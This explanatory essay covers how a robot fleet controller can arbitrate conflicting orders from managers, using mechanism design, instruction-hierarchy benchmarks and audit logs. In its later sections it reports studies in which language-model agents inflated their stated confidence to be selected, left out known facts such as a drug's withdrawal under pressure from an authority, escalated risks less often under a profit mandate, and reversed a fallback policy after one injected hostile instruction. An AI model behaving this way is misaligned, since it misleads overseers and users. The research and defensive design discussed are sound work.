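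Both papers propose the same remedy. The robot asks each person in turn to choose an action, and rewards the choice only if that person hasn't made it before. People would rather have good things sooner, so they choose actions in order of preference. An action scores 1 for each person who picks it first, 1/2 for each who picks it second, and so on. In the later paper's version, the robot picks an action purely at random half the time, and otherwise picks one with probability proportional to its score.

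The papers measure the result by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest possible total reward to the expected total that the robot achieves. With *m* actions, the distortion is at most a constant times √(*m* log *m*). This guarantee is weak for a fleet with thousands of possible routes.

The method isn't impressive in the warehouse either. The three traffic plans would score 2.33 for X, 1.67 for Y and 1.5 for Z, giving the managers an expected total of 14.8, compared with 14.7 for choosing a plan at random and 17 for choosing X. The method makes people reveal their full rankings, but it loses most of the benefit by leaving so much to chance.

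### Do commanders pay for their demonstrations?

Collegial mechanisms rely on people bearing the downsides of what they demonstrate, but most fleet orders take almost no effort to give. A manager can mark a job "urgent" with one extra click, and if the job turns out to be routine, other departments bear most of the harm.

A warehouse can get closer to the collegial model by learning from how managers use the robots already assigned to them. Suppose restocking has four robots for the shift and sends them to refill painkillers before batteries. Restocking suffers if that order is wrong, so the choice is good evidence of which job matters more to restocking. But it doesn't show whether the painkillers matter more than dispatch's truck. The controller can learn each department's priorities this way, but it needs another method to compare priorities across departments.

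Commanders also act for institutions, whose interests may differ from their own. A dispatch manager judged only on whether trucks run on time may not care that a false demonstration wastes the company's battery power. Sometimes the institution requires commanders to exaggerate. GAO's *Defense Inventory* (1991) describes an Army programme that required units to request high-priority service for repair parts whether or not they needed the parts urgently.

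The US Federal Supply Service, which bought goods for government agencies, also let its customers decide how urgent their requests were. GAO's *Need for Improvements in the Federal Supply Service's Priority Requisitioning System* (1978) found invalid codes on 79 percent of the high-priority requests it sampled in three regions. Some of those may have been mistakes, but a system that serves "urgent" requests first and charges nothing extra for the label gives customers a reason to exaggerate.

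Theory also gives a reason to expect this. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* cites a 1980 theorem by Aanund Hylland about one-off decisions with at least three options. If people can have any preferences, a strategy-proof and Pareto-efficient rule must pick a person at random and choose that person's favourite option. Any attempt to favour people with urgent needs leads everyone to report the highest urgency they can.

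### Making exaggeration cost something

Hylland's result covers one-off decisions, but most fleets make similar decisions every day, and priority budgets help in that case. Managers who waste credits on routine jobs have fewer left for urgent ones, so the controller doesn't need to know whether a job was really urgent.

In *Online Resource Sharing*, Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) study users who repeatedly bid tokens for one resource, and work out how well such a budget protects a user whose rivals behave badly. Suppose three managers with equal shares compete for the odd robot over 90 shifts and start with 30 tokens each. Ideally, the returns manager would get the robot in the third of shifts when it helps returns most. Over a long enough run, the manager can secure about 59% of that ideal, whatever the others bid.

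The manager bids only when the need is in the top third, and picks each bid at random between 0 and about 2.4 tokens. Rivals can learn to outbid a fixed amount, and a fixed bid guarantees only half the ideal. No system can guarantee everyone more than about 63% of the ideal. These results assume that one day's needs don't affect the next day's, which is unrealistic for a warehouse in December. Even so, they show that a commander can benefit from a budget without trusting the others.

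Self-driving cars at a junction may be the closest match to fleet traffic. Both *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019) and *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) consider this case, where the controller can't see how urgent each car's trip is. The same problem arises when two robots meet in a narrow aisle. Tokens may also work for decisions that affect everyone. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) offers a template in which participants report in each round how much they value a shared good and give up tokens for it when the mechanism provides it.

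Real money gives stronger incentives. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant pays for the loss their participation causes the others. Suppose the utilities in the traffic-plan table are in thousands of dollars. If everyone reports honestly, plan X wins. Without dispatch, the other two managers could have had a plan worth $8,000 to them together. X gives them only $7,000, so dispatch pays $1,000. The other two pay nothing, because X would still have won if either one had been absent.

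If restocking triples its reported utilities, Z wins. Dispatch and returns together lose 4 from the change, so restocking must pay 4 for a plan worth only 3 to it. It would have done better to report truthfully, because it would have gotten a plan worth 1 and paid nothing.

VCG normally requires people to state exact costs. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each person's costs from how that person compares pairs of options. The most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of questions per person, so halving that gain takes about four times as many questions. The method could work for dividing robot-hours between companies that already pay each other. It fits less well inside one company, where a manager may be willing to spend the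 department's money to hit a personal target.

Trading can also reveal information that teams would otherwise hide. On Cassini, NASA's mission to Saturn, instrument teams competed for mass, power and money. Matson (2005) writes in *Cassini/Huygens Resource Management* that when a manager controls the resources, teams try to hide whatever they aren't using in case they need it later. When they can trade, they have a strong reason to offer spare mass and power, which become worthless at launch. Unused robot-hours similarly become worthless at the end of a shift. Matson worked on the mission and favoured the exchange, and the account is not a controlled comparison.

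### Checking claims

Some claims about urgency are factual claims that the controller can check. If dispatch reports that a truck leaves at noon, the controller can check the booking now and the gate record later. It should ask for the departure time and calculate the priority itself, instead of letting the manager choose a label. It can't so easily check how much harm a late truck would do.

In the US military's supply system, the Defense Logistics Agency automatically lowers certain priority codes when a unit isn't on the list of those allowed to use them. But it keeps the unit's own statement of how urgently it needs the item. The agency also produces a monthly report to identify suspected abuse. These checks establish who may claim a high priority, but not whether the need is real.

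Delays can be an easy clue to collect that a request is less urgent than claimed. GAO's 1991 review found that customers missed the Defense Department's deadline for submitting about 61 percent of their high-priority requests. A unit that submits an urgent request late may not need the item urgently, although its paperwork may just be slow. A warehouse could look for similar clues, such as "urgent" pallets that sit untouched for hours after a robot delivers them.

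Penalties have to be large enough to make up for the lies that nobody catches. If a false label gains a manager ten minutes of robot time and the warehouse checks one label in five, the penalty must be more than 50 minutes. But a manager who fears losing 50 minutes over an honest mistake may hesitate to report a real emergency. Smaller penalties and more frequent checks would be better, if the warehouse can do that many checks.

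Another approach is to let influence depend on accuracy. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider people who report conditions such as traffic jams to a navigation service. The service later learns the truth from road sensors and gives more weight to those who were right. Hao and Duan prove that this makes honesty the best strategy. They also prove that the total loss compared with an ideal benchmark grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the service took the median report instead, the total loss would grow at a steady rate, because the median never gives full weight to the most accurate person.

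This result should apply well to disagreements about facts, such as whether a pallet is blocking aisle 4, but not to disagreements about goals, which can't be settled with sensor data. The weights should apply only to the facts, so that a poor forecaster doesn't also lose a say in the traffic plan, as could happen under Critch's rule.

Commanders may soon leave much of this reporting to software, but software can exaggerate too. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* tested language-model agents that reported how confident they were in their answers. When the system selected agents by reported confidence, the confidence they reported rose by an average of 0.218 compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of the eligible agents passed the cutoff. A scoring rule that penalised inaccurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still passed.

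### Strategy-proof learning from feedback

Recent work on strategic feedback mostly concerns language models. Developers often train these with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A fleet controller could learn the same way from managers' comparisons of routes or schedules.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest person can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method. In their example, the liar pretends to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, and this gives the liar enough influence to override everyone else on the features that do. They also prove that any strategy-proof method can achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where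 *k* is the number of people, or one third for the three warehouse managers.

The proposed compromise estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. It allows for estimation errors by choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable plausible values. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per person, provided the comparisons cover the possible behaviours well.

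In the earlier example, the managers wanted robots to spend 30, 9 and 21 minutes of each hour near the docks, so the median is 21. If dispatch claims 60 instead of 30, the median is still 21. If it claims less than 21, the median falls further from what it wants. The controller chooses the same 21 minutes as when everyone manipulated the average, but now it also learns what the managers really want.

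Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their results to tasks with many steps, which robots need. But they assume that the system can adjust every feature independently, and a fleet usually can't, because an hour near the docks is an hour away from the shelves. Suppose the managers want these divisions of each robot-hour:

| Minutes spent in | Dispatch | Restocking | Returns | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
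| Docks | 30 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| Shelves | 15 | 39 | 9 | 15 |
| Returns area | 15 | 12 | 30 | 15 |

Each manager's minutes add up to 60, but the medians add up to only 51. The controller has to assign the other nine minutes, and its rule for doing so may give the managers a new reason to lie. The median method is therefore safer for settings that don't have to add up to a fixed total, such as a speed limit and a minimum battery level.

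Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose instead to ignore how strongly people feel. The system settles each choice by a vote that counts only which side people are on, so nobody gains by exaggerating. They prove that this method is strategy-proof when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Following a randomly chosen person is a special case of the method. The usual impossibility results don't apply because they allow for a wider range of preferences.

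Ignoring how strongly people feel creates the same problem here as in the majority vote on traffic plans, because a mild majority can outvote someone who would suffer badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a person is chosen at random, there is no limit to how much worse the result can be than the best option. The loss was limited in data on people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and self-driving car dilemmas, because that pattern of disagreement didn't arise. Whether it arises among fleet commanders is an open question, but it is easy to imagine a department with a rare and very urgent need.

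Voting on each choice separately also suits chatbots better than robots, because a chatbot's answer to one user rarely affects its answer to the next, while a robot's choices depend on each other. Suppose aisles 4 and 5 work well together only if they run in opposite directions. Separate votes could easily leave both running towards the docks, so the managers should vote on the pair as one choice. Similarly, a controller that follows a randomly chosen manager should pick one for a whole job, because a robot that switched to a new random manager at every junction might never reach its destination.

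## Writing the arbitration rule and building it into a controller

A warehouse that has decided how to divide its robots, choose traffic plans and check managers' claims still has to combine those decisions into one rule. The rule must specify which check comes first, who settles conflicts that no check resolves, and what the robots do in the meantime. The warehouse must then decide which part of the controller applies the rule. If a language model reads the managers' messages, the model could apply the rule itself, or ordinary software could apply it after the model has identified what each manager wants.

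### A rule for twelve robots

This rule covers the three managers, the safety lead with a veto, the director and any fire officer who turns up:

```
SETTINGS, approved by the director
  Rank: fire officer 1, director 2, managers 3 (1 is highest)
  Minimum: a traffic plan must be worth at least 3 to every manager
  Timeout: 2 minutes

When an order arrives, the controller rejects it if the login fails, if part of the job is outside the sender's scope of authority, or if a veto that the sender cannot lift forbids the job. Otherwise, if one schedule fits this job and every accepted job, the controller accepts the order. If a higher-ranked job is in the way, it queues the order. If only lower-ranked jobs are in the way, it accepts the order and checks those jobs again from the start. If the conflict is over how many robots each manager gets, the controller applies the uniform rule and rotates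 any odd robot. If the conflict is over the traffic plan, it removes plans that a veto forbids or that miss the minimum, and if one remaining plan has the highest total utility, it runs that plan. If neither rule settles the conflict, the controller asks the director. If the director does not answer before the timeout, the controller keeps the accepted jobs and the current plan, and rejects the order.

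WHEN A VETO ARRIVES, send every job it forbids back to step 1.
WHEN A JOB ENDS, send queued orders back to step 1, oldest first.
WHEN A ROBOT LOSES ITS JOB, let it finish any action that is unsafe
  to interrupt, then send it to a waiting area.
```

The controller has to check permissions and vetoes before it weighs preferences. The exception in the second half of step 2 is easy to forget. Suppose the safety lead has closed aisle 4 because of a spill, and a fire officer orders the robots to leave the building through that aisle. Without the exception, the safety lead's ban would override the fire officer's order, even though nobody decided that it should.

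Step 6 is the weakest part, because managers can gain by misreporting their utilities. The minimum makes this worse by giving each manager nearly a veto. Dispatch could report that Y and Z are worth only 2 to it, which would leave no eligible plan and send the choice to the director. The controller should therefore calculate the utilities from truck bookings and stock records wherever it can.

### Returns asks for ten robots

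At the start of a shift, dispatch has three robots and restocking has five. The returns manager now orders ten for the whole shift. Her order passes step 1 because her login is valid and the job is within her authority. It passes step 2 because her routes don't use the closed aisle. Step 3 fails because the managers together want 18 robots all day and the fleet has 12. Step 4 doesn't apply because all three managers have the same rank.

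Step 5 settles the dispute. Dispatch keeps its three robots, restocking keeps its five for this shift, and returns gets four. The odd robot moves to returns next shift. The controller sends the returns manager a message that she has four robots because of step 5, and it doesn't notify the director.

Suppose restocking then asks for plan Y while the fleet is running plan X. X is worth only 1 to restocking, so step 6 removes it. Z has a higher total than Y (15 versus 12), so the fleet switches to Z, which no commander asked for.

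Neither step resolves the conflict when dispatch has booked the only goods lift for 11:50 and restocking needs it at the same time. The controller refers the conflict to the director, who is in a meeting. After two minutes without a reply, it keeps dispatch's booking and rejects restocking's request. This default favours whoever booked first, which is tolerable for occasional clashes. If they happen every day, the warehouse should add a step for lifts.

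The rule also saves the director's time. If one in ten of the 40 hourly conflicts reaches step 7, the director gets four questions an hour.

### Committing to a trade-off in advance

*Who Decides the Trade-off?* (Yamazaki, 2026) proposes that a principal should commit in advance to a "resolution policy", a deterministic rule for which constraint gives way when an AI agent can't meet them all. Under a deterministic rule, the same conflict always has the same outcome. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent without such a policy may sacrifice a different constraint each time the same conflict occurs, and nobody can reproduce the decision afterwards.

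Yamazaki ran 2,956 trials on two frontier models. Adding one fallback instruction to the prompt cut deviations from 84% to 0%, but one hostile instruction completely reversed that result. Yamazaki concludes that getting a model to comply is different from guaranteeing the outcome, and proposes a Deterministic Delegation Model that binds the outcome to the principal's choice.

To test this, Yamazaki used 2×2 designs, which try every combination of two factors with two settings each. The policy held regardless of the prompt's contents, the hostile text the attacker had inserted, or the kind of fallback the principal had chosen. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because a structural guarantee is supposed to prevent the prompt from changing the outcome. The prompt-only version failed easily, which is the more informative result.

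The warehouse's minimum of 3 is a small example of a resolution policy. With a minimum of 1, the fleet would run X. The director has to choose the minimum in advance and answer for the result. Step 6 rules out X even on a morning when it would be worth 100 to dispatch, but the director can still order it personally under step 4. However, Yamazaki's policy belongs to one principal. Independent tenants would first have to agree on the minimum, and probably on who may override it.

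*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), a study of AI agents doing audit work, also supports writing the rule down. The nine models behaved alike where professional standards were explicit but diverged where the standards left room for judgment. Under explicit standards, none gave way significantly when a client asked for a lower estimate, and eight escalated when the client hinted at a job offer. The experiment doesn't establish why, but two controllers built on different models would be more likely to agree about a written minimum than about what is "fair to restocking".

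### Three places to put the rule

A developer can put the rule in code outside the model, in the model's prompt or in its training:

| | Code outside the model | Instructions in the prompt | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to change the rule | Edit and test the code | Edit the text | Train again |
| Same result for the same orders | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| A case nobody foresaw | Needs a default, such as asking the director | The model improvises | The model improvises |
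| A manager's message can change the rule | No, if the code is secure | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Most of the warehouse's rule is best written in code, partly because developers can test code much more thoroughly. If each manager can claim between 0 and 12 robots, there are only 2,197 combinations of claims, and a program can check step 5 on all of them. A Google DeepMind proposal for AI agents similarly recommends defining permissions in code so that organisations can audit them and track versions, according to TechInformed's *Google DeepMind proposes intelligent delegation for enterprise AI agents*.

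The model can still turn "get the hospital pallets out before the noon truck" into an order with a destination, a deadline and a number of robots. But if it mistakenly turns the message into a request for all 12 robots, even perfect arbitration code will apply the rule to an order that nobody gave.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that principals have authorised in advance. An agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. When the agent can't be certain that an action is inside, it must be more confident before taking a more severe action. A warehouse might let a robot move an empty cart at 80% confidence, but require the manager's confirmation before it blocks a fire door if confidence is below 99%.

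Escalation rules also belong in code. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) examined models that had to decide whether to bring a risk to a company's board. They recommended doing so in 74.4% of cases when given no mandate about profit, 66.0% when given a "balanced" mandate, and 60.5% when told to maximise profit. A sentence about on-time deliveries in a robot controller's prompt might similarly make the controller less likely to escalate to the director, even if nobody changed the escalation rule.

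Having several AI agents discuss the decision may not help. In *DiscernBench* (2026), urgent or authoritative wording generally affected decisions more when agents with specialised roles deliberated than when one agent decided alone, even though the facts were the same.

### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench to test how well language models serve several users at once, and ran it on 26 models. Its authority task resembles applying step 4 from a prompt. The model receives an overall objective and requests from several employees, each with an authority level from 1 to 10, and must list which requests it accepts and which it refuses. For example, a chief executive might want to halt a project and announce it, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog.

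In the benchmark, the model receives all the requests together and can reply only once. The benchmark scores the model's choice of which requests to accept with F₁, which falls when the model accepts requests it should refuse or refuses requests it should accept. A second score, execution accuracy, measures whether the model carries out the accepted requests exactly. These requests have conditions that a program can check, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

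A model's two scores can be far apart. Qwen3-4B-IT scored 83.8 on choosing and only 57.9 on execution, while Grok-3-Mini scored 68.2 on choosing and 88.4 on execution. A fleet controller must do both well, because picking the right order is little use if the robot goes to the wrong bay.

Execution accuracy fell for nearly every model when users' requests conflicted:

| Model | Requests agree | Requests conflict |
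|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 86 | 62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64 | 50 |

Conflict may not explain the whole drop in scores. Yang and colleagues also gave four models the requests one user at a time. GPT-5.2 had scored 88.4 on agreeing requests and 77.3 on conflicting ones. With a single user, it scored 86.4 on requests from the first set and 77.7 on top-ranked requests from the second. Most of the gap remained without any disagreement, which suggests that the second set was harder for it. Qwen3-30B's score on the conflicting set, by contrast, rose from 60.2 to 71.2 when it served only one user, so the other users' requests had been lowering its score.

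GPT-5.2 also recovered only 46% of the requests that it could have accepted together, a mistake that would be expensive in a warehouse. Step 3 is meant to prevent this mistake, so that a controller that correctly puts dispatch's urgent job first doesn't needlessly refuse a restocking job that uses different robots.

### Helping the models choose

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies on the conflicting requests. One added a list of the users' verified identities and authority levels to the prompt, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. The other removed every lower-ranked request before the model saw it. In a separate test, they showed job titles that contradicted the stated authority levels. In 294 of the 368 scenarios, a junior employee or intern had the most authority, and the prompt explained that authority came from owning the task. These are the changes in execution accuracy, in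 percentage points:

| Model | Policy added to the prompt | Lower-ranked requests removed | Titles contradict authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | −5.8 | Not reported | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.4 | Not reported | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.0 | +15.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | +7.3 | −5.2 | +0.1 |

The written policy clearly helped Qwen3-30B and hurt Claude-Sonnet-4.5. The other two changes in that column could be due to chance. Chance could also explain Qwen3-30B's 5.2-point drop when the lower-ranked requests were filtered out, although Yang and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove context the model needs. For instance, a lower-ranked message might mention that bay 3 is full.

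This objection to filtering is weaker for a robot fleet, because the models in Muses-Bench had to write the reports, whereas a fleet's route planner can carry out an order without reading any messages. The controller could also keep the fact about bay 3 from a rejected order and drop the request.

Claude-Sonnet-4.5 seems to have relied partly on built-in assumptions about who is senior. The other three models followed the stated authority about as well as before. Warehouses often give authority to people with modest titles, such as a technician who can close an aisle that a regional vice-president wants open.

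### Up to twelve levels of authority

Models do much worse when they have to sort out many ranked instructions at once. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ManyIH-Bench, which has 853 tasks and up to 12 levels of authority. In the 427 coding tasks, the model must write a short program and is given 12 style instructions, such as whether to indent with tabs or spaces. The instructions have randomly assigned ranks, and the model must work out which ones to follow. The other 426 tasks add conflicting instructions to prompts from 46 real-world AI agents.

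The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.5%, although OpenAI had reported scores above 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. Zhang and colleagues estimate from human checks of the tasks that a good enough model could pass at least about 80%.

These scores are lower than a model would get on a single robot order, because a model passes a task only if it gets everything right. GPT-5.4 followed all the winning style instructions in 67.9% of the coding tasks. Each task had six such instructions on average, so if the model's errors were independent, it followed each one about 94% of the time. That is still too unreliable for the warehouse, where a controller with the same error rate would get two or three of the 40 conflicts wrong every hour.

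Accuracy fell as the tasks became more complicated. Sonnet 4.6 scored 24.1 percentage points lower on a version with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts than on one with six levels and no conflicts. The number of conflicts rose with the number of levels, so the test doesn't separate their effects. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to high increased its coding score from 15.5% to 60.9%.

The format of the ranks in the prompt also mattered. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each lost at least eight points when Zhang and colleagues replaced ranks such as 1, 2 and 3 with scores such as 91 and 55, where the highest score wins. Changing the scores by up to three points without changing their order flipped the result in 16.4% of GPT-5.4's coding tasks. Some of those flips may be ordinary variation between runs, but step 4 would produce no flips if it were written in code.

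The prompt in ManyIH-Bench also includes a rule that the later of two instructions with the same rank wins. This rule is fine for a test but not for three managers of equal rank.

### The place of an order in the prompt

The ten models in ManyIH-Bench date from early 2026 or before, and newer models may do better. But a more recent test found that models still had trouble with as few as two levels. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each scenario had conflicting instructions, and the researchers varied where those instructions appeared while keeping the wording fixed.

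When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the model followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on which model it was and whether it reasoned before answering. When they were in separate messages, it followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. A developer who merges managers' messages into one prompt could therefore unintentionally change which manager the model follows.

Many developers put their rules in the system message, which holds an operator's standing instructions and usually comes first. When an operator's instruction there conflicted with a later one, every Qwen model tested followed the later one in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction more often, in 63% and 76% of the conflicts where they followed either side. But on tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's instruction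 less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a labelled user message. Those tasks are closer to commanding a robot than writing a report is.

Stating the ranks explicitly helped, but no model obeyed even a two-level ranking in at least 95% of its usable replies. Qwen3.5-27B came close when it reasoned first. Across its tests with up to six levels, it obeyed the ranking in 98.5% of the replies that followed one of the instructions, but in only 87.1% of all usable replies, because it sometimes followed neither. The models also mentioned the conflict or hedged in less than 3% of the replies where they picked a side, so a manager whose order lost would usually get no warning.

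### Training on ranked instructions

Developers can also train a model to follow the higher-ranked instruction. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for a ranking that puts system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of software tools.

The training data consists of conflicts with a good reply and a bad one. In a warehouse example, the director orders robot 7 to bay 3 and a manager orders it to bay 9. The good reply sends it to bay 3. A common method, direct preference optimisation, compares how much training has raised the log-probability of each reply. If *m* is the rise for the good reply minus the rise for the bad one, the loss for that pair is

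log(1 + e^(−*km*)),

where *k* is a setting that controls how strongly the model responds. At the start, *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. When *km* reaches 2, the loss is 0.13, so the pair has little left to teach.

Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a version of this method to five levels. For comparison, they also trained a three-level model, merging the top three levels into one "system" level. This meant dropping about 17% of the training pairs, because the conflicting instructions in them now had the same rank. Its training started with conflicts between the highest and lowest levels and added closer ones later. Bolliger and Jäger conclude that five-level training preserves a broader ability to resolve conflicts, while three-level training produces narrower mastery of the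 usual system, user and tool levels. In a warehouse, the usual levels would group all three managers, and perhaps the fire officer, as "users".

The examples also have to resemble the fleet's conflicts. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) notes that existing training sets lack conflicts between two goals, such as orders sending one robot to two bays. The researchers generated 9,544 such pairs. They trained two small models on these pairs, on 6,306 pairs involving constraints, and on both sets together to compare the effects.

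A warehouse would need several other kinds of example. If every low-ranked order in the data loses, the model may learn to refuse low-ranked orders even when a robot is free. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) includes cases without a conflict in its test, and the training data needs them too. The data should also vary the sequence of the messages and which manager ranks higher, so that the model learns to read the ranking and not that dispatch always wins. When managers have equal rank, the good reply should hand the conflict to step 5 or 6.

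Reinforcement learning can replace the pairs of replies with a reward. The model tries an action, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the robot does what the winning order requires and 0 otherwise. For a fleet, that program would need a simulator, because a sensible order can still cause a jam two aisles away.

Even after training, a model may detect a conflict and still follow the wrong side. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues found that when system and user instructions conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's in only 10% of cases. Yet they could predict from the model's internal activity which instruction it would follow, with 97% balanced accuracy. By altering that activity, they raised genuine compliance with the system from 13% to 53%. These results are useful evidence about where the failure lies, but 53% compliance is far too low for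 a fleet.

### A reward with a weight for each commander

Training on ranked instructions rewards obedience to whoever ranks highest. A developer could instead reward the model for serving all the commanders, with an explicit weight for each:

reward = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + *w*₃*U*₃,

where *U*₁ is the first commander's utility from what the fleet does and *w*₁ is that commander's weight. With equal weights, the three traffic plans earn 17 for X, 15 for Z and 12 for Y. The model learns that Z is a near miss and Y a worse mistake, whereas a reward that only marked the right answer would give both of them 0.

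A weighted reward also lets a large benefit to one commander outweigh a small cost to a higher-ranked one. That would help the robotaxi passenger in labour, whose trip to hospital matters more than a slightly tidier street. But it would also let the fleet disobey a fire officer if obeying would make enough trucks late.

Giving the fire officer a huge weight doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the officer's utilities for two exit routes differ by 0.1, while a manager's differ by 9. The officer's weight must be more than 90 times the manager's for the officer's choice to win. If the officer's utilities differ by only 0.01, the weight must be more than 900 times as large. No fixed weight works for every difference, so the developer should enforce strict precedence separately and use weights only for commanders whose preferences may be traded off against each other.

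Yang and colleagues' formula for serving several users maximises a weighted sum, but only over actions that respect precedence and access rules. Muses-Bench tests special cases with fixed rules and leaves more general weights to future work, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model would learn a weighted compromise.

Building the weights into the reward also means retraining the model whenever a tenant gets a new contract. The developer could instead give the model the weights as input and vary them during training, but the model might still apply them only roughly. Adding up three numbers in code is easier and gives an exact result. A trained model is more useful for estimating the utilities, such as how much harm a late truck would do, because these are hard to write as a formula.

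### When good advice doesn't lead to good actions

A trained ranking can also depend on the wording of the task. *To Whom Do Language Models Align?* tested ten frontier models on 7,136 legal and medical scenarios in which user requests, institutional interests and professional standards conflicted. For example, a hospital administrator might want to cut costs when the medical evidence is against it.

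The models followed professional standards when asked for advice, but often didn't when asked to carry out a task with the same content, such as drafting a document. Whether they followed the user or the institution also differed between law and medicine, and the patterns varied between model families. The most common failure was leaving out important facts that were demonstrably available to the model. In one case, a model's reasoning included the fact that a drug had been withdrawn, but under pressure from an authority, the model recommended the drug without mentioning the withdrawal.

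A fleet controller might fail in the same way. It might correctly answer that a robot should not enter a closed aisle, but then include that aisle in a route when the director demands faster deliveries. The software that releases routes should check every route against the vetoes, regardless of the model's answers.

### From text to robots

Muses-Bench, ManyIH-Bench, and the legal and medical scenarios are all text tasks, as are the tests by Laddha and colleagues, including those where the model calls a tool. The models' failures on these tasks are good reasons not to rely on a model to judge who outranks whom, but the percentages don't estimate how often a robot would obey the wrong person. The study of typed robot plans, where two robots were sent to the same pickup, is closer to a real fleet, but it started from one operator's commands.

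The problem could be easier with robots because a fleet has a short list of possible actions, and code can block the worst of them. It could also be harder, because a fleet's orders arrive throughout the day, while the authority task in Muses-Bench presents them all together. A correct answer can also come too late. If a model takes 30 seconds to resolve a conflict, two robots may be left facing each other in an aisle for that long.

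A fairer test would put a model in charge of 12 simulated robots for a full shift. Three managers would send it overlapping orders, some with misleading claims of rank, and the safety lead would close an aisle halfway through. The researchers could then run the same orders through a coded version of the eight steps and count the robot-minutes each system gave to the wrong manager.

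## Auditing whose orders the fleet followed

The restocking manager who lost the goods lift to dispatch may suspect that the controller favours dispatch. To check, an auditor needs a record of the orders the controller overrode, with enough information to work out why it overrode them, because a record of where the robots went shows only the orders they followed.

### What the log has to contain

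For each decision, the controller should save the orders as they arrived, each sender's verified identity and scope of authority, the state of the fleet, the version of the arbitration rule, the outcome, and any override with the reason for it. Suppose the director came out of the meeting in time to step in over the lift. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | Restocking wants the goods lift at 11:50 for robot 2. Arrived 11:41:07 |
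| Original message | "Lift at ten to twelve please, frozen pallets" |
| Sender | Restocking manager, confirmed by staff card. May book lifts until 18:00 |
| Conflicting order | Dispatch has the lift at 11:50 for robot 7. Arrived 11:32:40 |
| State of the fleet | Both robots loaded and two minutes from the lift. No veto on either route |
| Rule | Version 12, which the director approved on December 1 |
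| Steps | No schedule fits both jobs. Equal rank. Controller asked the director at 11:41:08 |
| Outcome | No reply by 11:43:08. Dispatch kept the lift and restocking's order failed |
| Override | At 11:46:30 the director gave the lift to restocking. Reason: "stock is thawing" |

The log keeps the original message because a language model may have misread it. If the model took "ten to twelve" to mean between ten o'clock and noon, the controller might have given robot 2 the lift at 11:58. A log that held only the model's version of the order would make that decision look correct. The rule needs a version number because an auditor who judges a December decision by the rule in force in March may mistake a correct decision for an error. The director's reason is useful because an auditor can check it against the temperature records.

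Timestamps can mislead when computers' clocks disagree, so the MPAC protocol by Qian and colleagues attaches a counter called a Lamport clock to every important message. Each computer raises its counter with every event, and when a message arrives with a higher number, the computer raises its counter past that number. An order that responds to another order then always has the higher number, whatever the clocks show. Commits, conflict reports and decisions must also record the information they were based on. In a warehouse, this record could show whether a manager sent robots towards aisle 4 before or after learning that the safety lead had closed it.

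After a crash, MPAC's coordinator loads its latest snapshot and replays the log from there. An auditor could use the same method to reconstruct the fleet's state at 11:41, so the controller doesn't have to save every robot's position with every order. This works only if the log records every change, including each time someone steered a robot by hand.

Whoever runs the fleet usually keeps the log and may have the most to hide. The California State Assembly's paper recounts claims that Cruise showed officials video of its 2023 crash but paused it before the part where the car dragged the pedestrian. If those claims are true, Cruise misled the officials without altering any evidence. Under its current regulation, the California DMV can suspend a permit immediately when a company misrepresents safety information, but it must first discover the misrepresentation. An auditor should therefore get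 the whole log and choose which parts to examine.

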